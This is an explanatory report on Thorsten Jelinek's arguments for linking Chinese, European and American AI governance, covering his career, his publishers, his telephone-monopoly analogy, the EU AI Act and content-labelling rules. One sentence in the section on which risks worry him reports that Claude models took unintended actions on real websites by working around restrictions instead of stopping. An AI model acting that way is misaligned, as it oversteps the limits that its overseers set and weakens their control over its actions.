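# Thorsten Jelinek on cooperation between China, Europe and the United States in AI governance

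## Who is Thorsten Jelinek, and where does he make his case?

Thorsten Jelinek is a German policy researcher who works on the international politics of digital technology. For years he was Europe director of the Taihe Institute, a think tank in Beijing that closed in September 2025. He makes his case in policy briefs, a short book, interviews and essays for Chinese state media. He argues that rivalry over technology is splitting the world, and that China, Europe and the United States should connect their rules for artificial intelligence (AI) through institutions that other countries can join. Most of his proposals address the whole world or all three powers.

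### The terms of the debate

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that steer how people build and use AI. It includes the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as well as a company's promise to test a model before release. This breadth can help cooperation, because governments that would never adopt the same law may still accept the same technical standard.

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to make its own choices about data, networks and digital technology and carry them out. Legal authority alone is not enough, because a government may have full legal power over its mobile network and still depend on foreign suppliers for the equipment in it.

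Decoupling means deliberately cutting trade, technology and research ties between rival economies. The EU says it pursues a narrower policy called "de-risking", which means reducing dependence on China in a few sensitive areas while leaving most trade alone. Chinese leaders have objected to both terms. Export controls, or government limits on selling certain goods abroad, are among the main tools of both policies. In the AI debate, "export controls" mostly refers to the limits on advanced chips for China that the US introduced in October 2022 and has revised several times since.

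Jelinek addresses many of his proposals to the G20, a group of 19 large economies plus the European Union and the African Union. The G20 has a rotating presidency and no permanent secretariat, and its declarations do not bind its members. The T20, or Think 20, is the network of think tanks that sends policy proposals to the G20. A proposal in the T20's closing communiqué has the backing of other researchers but is still far from being adopted by governments. Jelinek also wants a larger say for the Global South, the developing and emerging economies mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Chinese government counts China among them, although only the United States rivals China in AI.

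### Career

Jelinek studied business information systems in Berlin and organisational and social psychology at the London School of Economics, then took a doctorate in social and political sciences at Cambridge. The fullest account of his later career is *Thorsten Jelinek*, a profile on the website of the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental partnership for satellite and environmental data. It lists undated positions at Siemens, Airbus, McKinsey, the media group Bertelsmann and the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. He was also an associate director at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos. According to the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, he worked at the Forum and held management jobs in the technology industry before becoming a policy researcher.

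By May 2019 he was Taihe's European director, and in that role he took part in many international forums. He contributed to the United Nations' High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation and to the advisory group of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. A 2022 speaker biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, titled *Dr. Thorsten Jelinek*, also lists an advisory seat on an OECD initiative on trust in business.

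Jelinek has contacts in Berlin and Brussels as well as Beijing. He spoke and moderated at the Belt and Road Forums of 2017, 2019 and 2023, China's summits on its overseas infrastructure programme. He also sat on a task force of the Federation of German Industries, travelled to China with German government delegations, and spoke at the European Parliament on relations between China and the West and on 5G mobile networks. His career as a go-between probably explains much about his writing, in which he treats rivalry as a problem for negotiators to solve and seldom as a contest that one side should win.

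According to the Group on Earth Observations, he is now a research fellow at Hertie's Centre for Digital Governance and a visiting professor at the aerospace information institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's national research academy. He is also managing director at Wermuth Asset Management, an investment firm in Berlin.

Taihe is no longer on this list. A version of the Group on Earth Observations' profile *Thorsten Jelinek* from about 2024 described him as the institute's Europe director, and his byline on an April 2025 essay still named Taihe. A newer version of the profile, which lists publications from 2026, does not mention it. Neither version gives a reason or date for the change. Taihe closed between the essay and the newer profile, but he may have left before it closed.

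### The Taihe Institute

Taihe opened in Beijing in 2013. *Taihe Institute*, published by the World Economic Forum, describes a think tank with research centres in the United States and Germany and about 100 experts. Their fields ranged from economics and law to military affairs, information security and public diplomacy (efforts to influence opinion in other countries). It published a monthly magazine in English, *TI Observer*, for which it sought contributions from diplomats, officials and business people.

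Such an institute probably could not depart far from the government's line on subjects that the leadership cared about. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, finds that under Xi Jinping "room for truly independent think tanks has become negligible", and that even private ones work under political supervision. It adds that Chinese think tanks active abroad often carry Beijing's messages into private forums and semi-official meetings with foreign officials. MERICS has its own history with Beijing, which sanctioned it in 2021. Its finding also concerns the whole sector, so it cannot show how Taihe handled any one author.

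In August 2021 Taihe co-published a report that blamed the United States for the global spread of COVID-19, at a time when Chinese officials were making similar accusations. Nothing ties Jelinek to the report, but it shows that the institute was willing to put its name to a government campaign, which is relevant context for his Taihe publications.

The institute closed on 12 September 2025. The Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* linked the closure to the fall of Gao Yichen, a former vice minister of State Security, China's civilian intelligence ministry. The Communist Party later expelled Gao, whom its investigators accused of collusion between politics and business (Cui, 2026, *Former security official expelled from Party for serious violations*, *China Daily*). The accusations against Gao are not evidence of wrongdoing by Taihe's foreign fellows. But if *Lianhe Zaobao* is right, the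 institute was closer to the security apparatus than a foreign reader would have guessed from its description at the World Economic Forum.

### Who owns the outlets

Jelinek's shorter pieces and interviews appeared largely in Chinese media for foreigners, including *China Daily*, *Beijing Review*, *China Today* and the television channel CGTN. All four belong to the party-state. The Communist Party's Publicity Department runs *China Daily*. It also oversees China International Communications Group, which publishes *Beijing Review* and *China Today*, and China Media Group, the state broadcaster that includes CGTN. The *Global Times*, which interviewed him in 2019, is a sister paper of the party's *People's Daily*.

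Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, withdrew CGTN's licence in February 2021 because the channel lacked editorial independence. According to Reporters Without Borders (RSF), Ofcom based this finding on official documents showing that the Chinese Communist Party had directly controlled CGTN since 2018. China banned BBC World News a week later.

Party ownership of a newspaper is a better guide to what an article leaves out than to what it contains. Editors at such a newspaper have good reason to print a European who calls for cooperation and criticises American restrictions, but little reason to print his views on Chinese censorship or Beijing's own drive for technological self-reliance. If an essay by Jelinek omits those subjects, it is hard for readers to tell whether the omission reflects his opinion, his tact or an editor's cut. His book provides a partial check because it comes from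 an academic publisher, Springer Nature. If he makes the same argument in the book and in the newspaper essays, the newspaper cannot be the only reason he makes it.

### Interests to bear in mind

The clearest conflict of interest concerns 5G. In May 2019, while the US government was pressing its allies to keep Huawei out of their new mobile networks, the *Global Times* asked Jelinek what Europeans thought of the company (Li and Bai, 2019). The introduction to the interview, *Europe Pressed Between China-US Trade Spat*, described him as Taihe's European director and a former associate director of the World Economic Forum, but omitted that he had held positions at Huawei and its main Chinese competitor, ZTE.

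He has not hidden these jobs. Both versions of his Group on Earth Observations profile name the two companies. But Hertie and the author note for his book at the bookseller Schweitzer Online mention only managerial positions in the "ICT industry" (information and communications technology). This vagueness is a pity for a book on digital sovereignty, because Chinese network equipment is one of the main things European governments have in mind when they use that phrase.

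Jelinek's former employment matters because whether a Chinese supplier is safe to have in a national network depends partly on facts that outsiders cannot inspect, such as how the company would respond to a demand from its government. Readers have to rely on an author's judgement on such questions, and former employment can bias that judgement in either direction. His also gives him knowledge of the industry that most commentators on 5G lack. His arguments about the cost of excluding suppliers and the damage from incompatible standards rest on evidence that anyone can check, so readers can assess them without considering who he used to work for.

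Jelinek now works on sustainable technologies and AI at Wermuth, and an investor in those fields would generally gain from open markets and compatible rules. He also co-founded GemeinWerk, which helped set up Bauform eG, a digital cooperative for the German construction industry whose purpose is "trusted and sovereign data exchange". So although he wrote a book about the trap of digital sovereignty, he has a stake in a project that sells a version of it. The two are compatible if he objects to states walling themselves off but not to companies keeping control of their own data. It would be wrong to read him as an opponent of sovereignty in every form.

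### The main texts

Six texts carry most of his case.

- 2020: a policy brief for the T20, written with Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi, proposes a G20 Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (CCGAI). The journal *AI and Ethics* published a version of it, and the brief fed into the communiqué that the T20 presented to G20 leaders that year.
- 2023: *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, a short book with the subtitle *Avoiding the Return of Silos and a Divided World*, is his longest treatment of the subject. He warns in it that states in pursuit of digital independence can end up dividing the world.
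- Late 2023: *TI Observer* interviewed him. Since the magazine belonged to Taihe, his own employer was asking the questions.
- April 2024: the essay "Convergence despite differences" looks for common ground between Chinese, European and American AI rules.
- 27 April 2024: in brief remarks to CGTN (2024) he granted that China's rise poses challenges for the United States and called for a shift from rivalry to reciprocity. His reason was economic: "Innovation is the only area which has no diminishing returns." If that holds, one country's progress need not come at another's expense. The remark does not deal with military uses of AI, where it may.
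- April 2025: the essay "AI reshapes race for digital sovereignty" carries the argument of the book into the competition over AI.

Jelinek also has a larger body of work on related subjects. In 2018 he wrote a chapter on relations between China and the West for a volume from two European cultural institutes, and in 2023 a paper on the future of the Belt and Road Initiative for a German business association. His older profile also lists an article, then forthcoming, on Earth-observation data and a "green" Belt and Road for *Zhongguo Wangxin*, a magazine of China's internet regulator. The 2025 and 2026 publications on his newer profile are mostly scientific collaborations. They cover productivity in construction, AI in scientific research, AI models for Earth observation, and "artificial subjectivity". Neither profile lists a title about an AI arrangement between China and the European Union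 alone. When Jelinek writes about Europe and China together, he nearly always includes the United States as the third party, and he usually proposes a forum for everyone.

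## Why does he think the pursuit of digital sovereignty can divide the world?

Jelinek bases his warning about AI on the history of the telephone. He tells that history in full in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* and briefly in *From Past to Future*, a post for the Hertie School's blog.

### The telephone monopolies

For most of the 20th century a single operator, usually an arm of the state, ran the telephone service in each rich country. Governments believed only a monopoly could recover the cost of building a national network. Five operators dominated the world market: AT&T in the United States and the national companies of Britain, Germany, France and Japan. They led research, controlled supply chains and exported their proprietary technology. At home, officials set prices, and profits from long-distance calls kept local calls cheap.

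From 1865 to the 1980s the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) backed this system. It allocated radio frequencies, handled technical questions and oversaw connections between countries, and it accepted the monopolies as the normal way to run a network. Jelinek regards the result as one of the most influential cartels in history. Operators in poorer countries earned little from local calls and carried few of the lucrative long-distance ones. The ITU did not help them bargain or obtain technology, and the rich countries set aside too little money to make up for this. These operators therefore never gained the expertise to build their own industry.

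Liberalisation began in the United States in the 1960s, and in 1974 the government took action against AT&T. Britain and Japan dismantled their monopolies by the mid-1980s, and the European Union ended its last ones in 1998. Jelinek credits this period with a surge of private investment, common standards and a global innovation system. But he also notes that Washington used the strength of American companies to shape internet standards and threatened Japan with sanctions to open its market. He blames Japan's later stagnation on the Plaza Accord of 1985, an agreement among five governments to weaken the dollar, though many economists dispute this link.

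China is the exception in his account. It had fewer than two million telephones in 1978. From the early 1980s the government funded a national research programme. It cut import tariffs and bought Western equipment with development-bank loans, but it required foreign companies to share technology with state firms, form joint ventures and build factories in China. It also let domestic manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, compete fiercely with each other and with foreign ones. Jelinek argues that China had overtaken the West in mobile communications by the time of 4G networks. He mentions accusations that Chinese manufacturers copied Western technology but gives the government's strategy more of the credit.

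### From telephones to AI

Jelinek calls the present period a "grand re-regulation". Governments are again taking control of digital industries, but where they once wanted economic growth, they now act mainly out of rivalry and fear for their security. He accepts the goal of digital sovereignty, which he traces to the principle of self-determination in the UN Charter, but he objects to what governments do in its name.

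Jelinek describes a worsening chain of reactions. The United States set out to contain China's rise, under Donald Trump and then Joe Biden, and China pushed harder for self-reliance. European officials began to warn that others could use Europe's dependencies against it, while Washington came to see European privacy and security rules as protectionism against American companies. He speaks of a trap because a move that a government considers defensive can look hostile to everyone else.

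He thinks latecomers lose most because they have the least technology of their own when the barriers go up. In his late-2023 interview with *TI Observer*, he added that AI-driven automation, combined with new industrial policies in rich countries, could prevent poor countries from growing as they traditionally have, by moving rural workers into factories. He was also suspicious of large AI companies that ask for regulation. Regulation of early American telephone and railway companies ended a chaotic period without rules, but it also brought monopolies that lasted for most of the century.

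### The argument in *China Daily*

In *AI reshapes race for digital sovereignty*, Jelinek (2025) applies this argument to the AI race. The essay is much more partisan than the blog post. He describes the American chip controls as driven primarily by "a raw attempt to contain China" and does not mention Washington's stated reasons for them.

Those reasons were mainly military. When the US Commerce Department announced the controls in October 2022, it argued that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Chips are hard to divide into civilian and military goods, because the same processor can train a chatbot or a targeting system. China also has an official policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian research. Still, a US official's statement gives Jelinek's reading some support. In September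 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that in advanced chips America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government that wanted only to keep certain chips out of weapons would not need the largest possible lead. "Contain" therefore fairly describes part of the policy, but Jelinek treats that part as nearly all of it. He is also wrong that the first controls on American-designed chips came in 2022, since the Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from many of them in 2019 and 2020.

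The essay's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that startled investors in January 2025 with a capable model that it had trained on limited hardware. Jelinek concluded that others could still catch up through better software engineering "rather than pouring billions into compute infrastructure". ("Compute" is the industry's word for processing power.)

Chinese developers have since gained ground. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late October its successor ranked fourth on the testing firm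 Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best American model, Park (2026) reported in Korean for the *Electronic Times*.

Estimates of the remaining gap vary with the test. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public science test, the model scored 90%, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the unpublished result probably deserves more weight. CAISI is hardly neutral, since its parent agency NIST counts it as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", but it committed to its tests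 before seeing the results.

The gap may also widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on "distillation" (training one model on another's outputs) could cause a lag of up to nine months.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, complicates Jelinek's explanation of the catch-up. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of having distilled American models since 2024, and alleged that this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost of $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also quotes an analyst, Brendan Burke, who credits engineering. He says Chinese researchers were short of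 chips and so found a way to use much less computing power when a model calculates how each piece of a text relates to the others. Both explanations can be true, but to the extent that distillation helped, the Chinese companies relied on the billions that their American rivals had spent, and a country that followed Jelinek's advice would need a leader to learn from.

Jelinek also cites DeepSeek as evidence that strict regulation does not hold back innovation, because China regulates AI tightly and its industry flourishes. One success shows that the two can coexist, but not that the rules did not slow innovation, since nobody knows how the same companies would have done under lighter ones. He describes the Chinese rules as a means to ensure safety and security and leaves out that they also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The omission stands out because he quotes Trump's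 demand for AI "free from ideological bias" in the next paragraph.

Jelinek predicts that if Chinese companies keep their models open, China will not become the next AI hegemon but will foster "a more inclusive form of dominance". A company makes a model open by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that others can run and adapt the model on their own machines. This benefits poorer countries. According to Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures the use of AI in business, Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the price of American models. The Chinese government also cannot switch off a model that a hospital in Nairobi, for example, has already downloaded.

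It is still dominance, however. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) describes open models as one of four pillars of Chinese strategy, alongside self-reliance, the spread of AI through the domestic economy and cooperation with the Global South. Chinese companies could keep their next models closed if openness no longer benefited them, and users who had built on the earlier ones would have to pay or fall behind. Openness also poses a security risk that Jelinek does not take into account. The British institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall them.

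Jelinek mistakenly writes that the latest American measure was the formation of a "National Security Council" to reduce supply-chain dependencies and win the competition over 5G and 6G. The White House has had a body of that name since 1947. He almost certainly meant the Council on National Security within the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. The FCC announced the council three weeks before the essay appeared and describes its goals in nearly the same words. The council is an internal group with members from eight of the FCC's bureaus and offices, so the error makes a modest reorganisation look like a change at the top of government. The essay omits the council's other goal, protection against cyberattacks and espionage.

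### "Digital Westphalia"

Near the end of the essay, Jelinek writes that the countries of the Global South can benefit from a "Digital Westphalia". The phrase alludes to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, the conventional starting point for an order of sovereign states. It is surprising that he welcomes this, since he wrote a book about the trap of digital sovereignty.

He does not define the term. The fullest account available comes from Powell, in *Digital Westphalia*, an article in the same issue of *TI Observer* as Jelinek's interview. Warwick Powell, an Australian adjunct professor and company chairman, describes an order in which states govern the information systems on their territory while agreed protocols let those systems work together, even between states that distrust each other. It has five features:

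- States set the rules for data. Powell's example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.
- Software and chip designs are open source, so that a few companies cannot charge everyone else for access to basic infrastructure.
- Societies have authorities whose factual claims people broadly accept. Powell does not think that governments need to decide what is true.
- Distributed ledgers, which are records that many parties hold at once, replace trust in a single record-keeper. Cryptography lets companies prove a fact to a foreign partner without handing over the data behind it.
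- Governments treat data systems as public goods and put the public interest above private profit.

Powell says little about who would write the protocols or what would happen to a state that broke them. He also claims that China's position on digital governance "readily accommodates" the GDPR, which is optimistic. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company could not show that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China had access to it.

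Jelinek tries to resolve the contradiction by distinguishing capacity from protectionism. In the essay, digital sovereignty means building technological capability "without resorting to protectionism and coercion". This distinction works well enough in easy cases. Training engineers gives a country more options without reducing anyone else's, whereas banning a foreign supplier reduces the options of others.

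China's rise, the main success story in his history, does not fit the distinction between building capacity and protecting markets. China built its telecoms industry partly by requiring foreign companies to hand over technology in order to enter its market. Jelinek defends this kind of policy in his blog post: "Often, a phase of domestic market protection is necessary." If countries often build capacity through protection, he cannot use the distinction to separate good sovereignty from bad. He could make an exception for latecomers, allowing them to protect their markets while they learn. That would suit his concern for the Global South, but China could no longer claim the exception in mobile networks, where by his account it now leads. In the *TI Observer* interview he conceded that the trend towards digital sovereignty had already begun to "blur the lines" between self-determination and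 protectionism.

### Does the comparison with telephones hold?

Parts of Jelinek's argument apply to AI. Frontier AI needs enormous investment that only a few companies can afford, and their governments increasingly support them. The United States has 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Jelinek's point that a country doesn't learn to make equipment by buying it also applies well to a government that rents its AI from an American cloud company.

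The comparison with telephone monopolies is much weaker for models than for chips and data centres. A telephone monopoly could legally exclude competitors from its territory, while AI developers compete across borders, and no international body protects them as the ITU protected the old operators. Anyone with suitable hardware can also copy an open-weight model, which was impossible with a telephone network. China's access to hardware, however, has become more restricted, because the US government forbids the sale of the best chips to Chinese buyers, whereas the old monopolies willingly exported their equipment.

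It also creates a problem for Jelinek's preferred future. He writes that a Digital Westphalia would stand in "stark contrast" to the age of telephone monopolies. But in that age each state controlled its own network, and common technical rules let a caller in Paris reach New York, which is very close to Powell's definition. Sovereignty and shared protocols coexisted for more than a century, and by Jelinek's account poorer countries still lost. They lacked technology, money and bargaining power. An AI order meant to help them would have to supply those things as well as connect national systems.

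### Is fragmentation always bad?

Jelinek mostly assumes that a divided digital world is a worse one. Robbins (2026), a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, disputes this. He accepts that digital sovereignty may split the internet to some extent but thinks its critics are defending a system that does not deserve it. Online services collect vast amounts of personal data to sell advertising, and he links targeted advertisements to election tampering and the spread of conspiracy theories. He argues that a more fragmented internet is worth accepting until countries agree on rules that protect privacy and democracy.

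Robbins also answers the charge of protectionism by arguing that laws such as the GDPR restrict practices, so a company from any country can comply with them. This gives a clearer test than Jelinek's distinction, because a reader can check whether a rule depends on what a company does or on where it comes from. Most of the GDPR passes. The American chip controls fail because they apply to buyers in particular countries, and bans that name Huawei also fail. A government could still defend such measures on security grounds, but it would have to make that case openly.

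Robbins is writing about consumer services, and his argument is weaker for AI research and safety, where separation does harm that privacy cannot offset. If researchers in one country discover a dangerous flaw in a type of model, everyone else who uses that type needs to know.

### American and Chinese restrictions

Jelinek is more even-handed in some places than in others. His blog post names China's "self-reliance" alongside Europe's "de-risking" as a symptom of the slide into protectionism, and his book has a section on China's pursuit of "cyber sovereignty". In the *China Daily* essay, he criticises only American and European restrictions. He does not mention that four months before the essay appeared, China had banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

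He is partly right to present China's recent push for self-reliance as a reaction to American containment, but some Chinese controls came first. China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, before the main American measures against Huawei, and Beijing had by then been blocking major American websites for years. *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty*, an academic article on the idea's origins, recounts how the law set rules for keeping data inside the country and laid the groundwork for later controls on platforms and infrastructure. Robbins counts China's data-localisation laws among the strictest in the world.

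In the interview, Jelinek gave a partial reply. He said that criticism of China for coercive and unfair practices describes conduct that "mirrors past Western industrial practices". This is largely right as history, and it is a good answer to Western officials who forget their own countries' record, but it does not excuse the conduct. He condemns the old monopolies because they kept poorer countries out, and the same objection would apply to China if it used its market power that way.

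### What separation would cost Europe

The best figures on what Europe would lose come from MERICS's *AI entanglements*, a study with funding from the German foreign office. It counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. Such papers rose from about 5% of Europe's AI output in 2017 to about 10% in 2021. They also attracted more citations than European papers in general, which fits Jelinek's remark to CGTN that innovation has no diminishing returns. Britain took part in about 47% of them, so the total considerably overstates the EU's own ties.

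The financial links are small. Chinese investors joined 98 of 8,037 investment deals in European AI companies over the same six years, or 1.2%, and European investors joined 3.7% of the deals in China. The data stop in 2022, just as the American chip controls began, so these shares may have changed since.

The same study offers more evidence for Washington's concerns than Jelinek does. In 16,386 of the joint papers, about 44%, at least one Chinese author belonged to an institution that the military controls or has close ties to. Many of those papers may be harmless, since such universities also work on medicine and the environment, but others are harder to defend. In 2022, for example, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich and colleagues from a Chinese military university published a paper on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, a step towards automated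 targeting.

MERICS concludes that a broad break is unrealistic and would be damaging. It recommends that European governments stop the most dangerous projects, help universities check their partners and leave the rest alone. Jelinek could accept much of this, although it is a careful version of the "de-risking" that he lists as a symptom of the trap.

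## Where does he think Chinese, European and American AI rules can meet?

Jelinek thinks China, Europe and the United States can share a risk-based method of regulation, in which rules become stricter as the possible harm from a use of AI grows. He does not expect them to adopt the same AI law. In *Convergence despite differences* (2024), he argues that all three were moving towards this method, each in its own way.

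### Three systems in April 2024

The EU's AI Act is a single law that covers nearly all uses of AI and sorts them into four risk tiers. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Limited-risk uses must be transparent, and the rest carry no binding duties.

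In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It combined guidance for sectors such as transport and health care with measures to attract talent and support research. It placed special emphasis on "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could also serve dangerous purposes. Jelinek noted that much of the American approach concerned security. For example, the government wanted access to developers' safety data and proposed that cloud companies vet their foreign customers.

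China regulated one problem at a time, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, calls this a "vertical" approach and the EU's single law a "horizontal" one. Jelinek praises China's use of public consultation and mentions that the government had approved more than 40 AI models for public use since November 2023. He presents the approvals as a sign of support for innovation, but companies needed the state's permission, which the EU does not require for an ordinary chatbot.

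All three therefore tended to concentrate on the uses or models that worried them most. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* supports Jelinek here, finding that all three sort AI by risk. It also warns that their rules are increasingly used as tools of geopolitical competition.

### What he wants to connect

Jelinek wants communication channels between the many international initiatives on AI. He also wants "governance interoperability", which means arrangements that let different national rules work together without becoming identical. For example, many countries accept each other's driving licences even though their driving tests differ.

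Jelinek takes the idea of interoperability from a UN advisory body, as he explains in *AI governance*, a companion post on EU and US rules for the Hertie School's blog. He also calls for a "harmonised approach" in the post, and in the essay he hopes the channels will gradually reduce the differences between countries. Harmonisation is much more demanding than interoperability because it requires governments to change their rules. He does not say which rules to connect first or who would decide that two of them are compatible.

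### Mistakes about the AI Act

Jelinek wrongly writes that strict duties apply to generative AI only when it counts as a high-risk application. The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and this chapter applies whatever people use the models for. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who offer such models in the EU must document them, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video.

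Much tougher duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

He also writes that the Act exempts open-source models unless someone deploys them in high-risk settings. The exemption is narrower than that. Developers of free and open models can skip some of the paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. A Chinese company that releases a very large open model in the EU would have to meet the full set of obligations.

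The first mistake is odd, because in his late-2023 interview Jelinek had described the EU's plan for strict rules on the largest models and called it a possible way forward. It also weakened his case, because Biden's order singled out the most powerful models too, and he left out one of the closest parallels between the European and American rules.

His claim that the Act has no competitive dimension is a smaller error. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists support for innovation, especially in smaller companies, as part of the law. But he is right that the Act applies to foreign companies and that this could cause friction with Washington.

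### How his expectations turned out

Jelinek warned that a new president could easily revoke the American order, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Jelinek had identified the weakest part of the convergence he was describing, though the warning was a safe one because any president can cancel a predecessor's order. By early 2026, states were writing many of the new American rules. The University of Turku cites California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to reduce risks, and describes federal efforts to override such state laws. A foreign government that wants to connect its rules with American ones now has to deal with this unsettled dispute between the federal government and the states.

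Jelinek thought China was likely to introduce a dedicated AI law by 2025, but it still had no national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a Chinese news report on plans to speed up AI legislation. The day before, an official at the state planning agency had promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law. Two days later the national legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, Antarctica and other subjects, but none on AI, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) shows. The legislature had put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

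Meanwhile, China continued to regulate AI, adding an article on it to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. In December of that year, according to the legal guide Chambers, it published draft rules for AI companions and other services that imitate human personalities. Jelinek's account of China's issue-by-issue method has therefore proved more accurate than his forecast that a general law would soon follow.

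The AI Act is also behind schedule. In his companion post Jelinek expected it to take effect over 36 months. After an amendment in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the process will take about 48. In early December 2026 the timetable stood as follows:

- Eight bans have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on AI that generates child abuse material or intimate images without consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.
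- The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026. The amendment did not defer them, as the law firm Steptoe points out in Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.
- The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026.
- The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
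- The rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws will follow on 2 August 2028.

The delay matters for Jelinek's argument because the high-risk tier is central to the European method, and other governments cannot yet see how it works in practice, let alone connect their own rules to it.

### Which risks worry him?

In the 2023 interview Jelinek suggested that the greatest danger might be people who use AI maliciously, rather than AI that causes harm by accident. He favoured strict rules for the largest models and lighter ones for smaller models, so that small developers could keep innovating. He also wanted companies to show that their systems are safe, instead of leaving regulators to prove that they are not.

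He described AI as statistical relationships between the products of human thought. In his view, human thinking is a biological sense, like sight or hearing, that AI does not reproduce. His case for strict rules on the largest models does not depend on this view, because a system can do harm without thinking like a person.

By 2026 he had a different worry, that people may lose their say in how machines interpret the world if many machines coordinate with each other. Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026), in *The Post-Turing Condition*, argue that current language models only manipulate representations, such as words and symbols. A machine reaches what they call "artificial subjectivity" when it combines these with perception and keeps an up-to-date view of its surroundings from its own position. The term does not imply consciousness. If many such machines then compare their views and coordinate,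 the result is "synthetic sociality". For instance, delivery robots and a traffic system might decide between themselves which streets count as unsafe, with no way for residents to object.

Their remedy is "quadrangulation", a design in which machines cannot settle on an interpretation without referring to a human who can dispute it. This dependence would be built into what the system learns, whereas ordinary human oversight comes from outside the system. The paper contains no experiment or technical design, so a regulator could not yet check whether a product meets the principle.

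Jelinek still does not think AI has a human-like mind, but he now describes harm that can occur without a malicious person. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Such incidents are a reason to take accidents more seriously than he did in 2023, although they do not show machines forming a society of their own. Rival governments may also find it easier to cooperate on accidents than on misuse, because they disagree about what counts as misuse.

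### An example: labels on AI-generated content

Jelinek gives no worked example of interoperability. Labels on AI-generated content, which his essay does not discuss, are a good test because China and the EU both require them. The comparison below uses the English text of the Chinese rules in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the accompanying technical standard in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

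| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The AI service adds it where content could mislead the public | Professional users add it to deepfakes and to some texts on matters of public interest |
| Hidden mark | A set field in the file's data, which identifies the company and the item | Any machine-readable mark that is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable |
| Online platforms | Must check files for hidden marks and label posts | No general duty to check posts under Article 50 |
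| Private users | Must declare AI-generated content when they post it | Outside the Act |
| Art and satire | No special rule | A lighter form of disclosure for deepfakes |
| Start date | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; for hidden marks from older systems, 2 December 2026 |

China's rules are far more specific. The height of a label's text on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio label can be a rhythm of short and long tones that spells "AI" in Morse code. Companies have adapted. The Chinese developer Zhipu's chatbot, for example, adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025).

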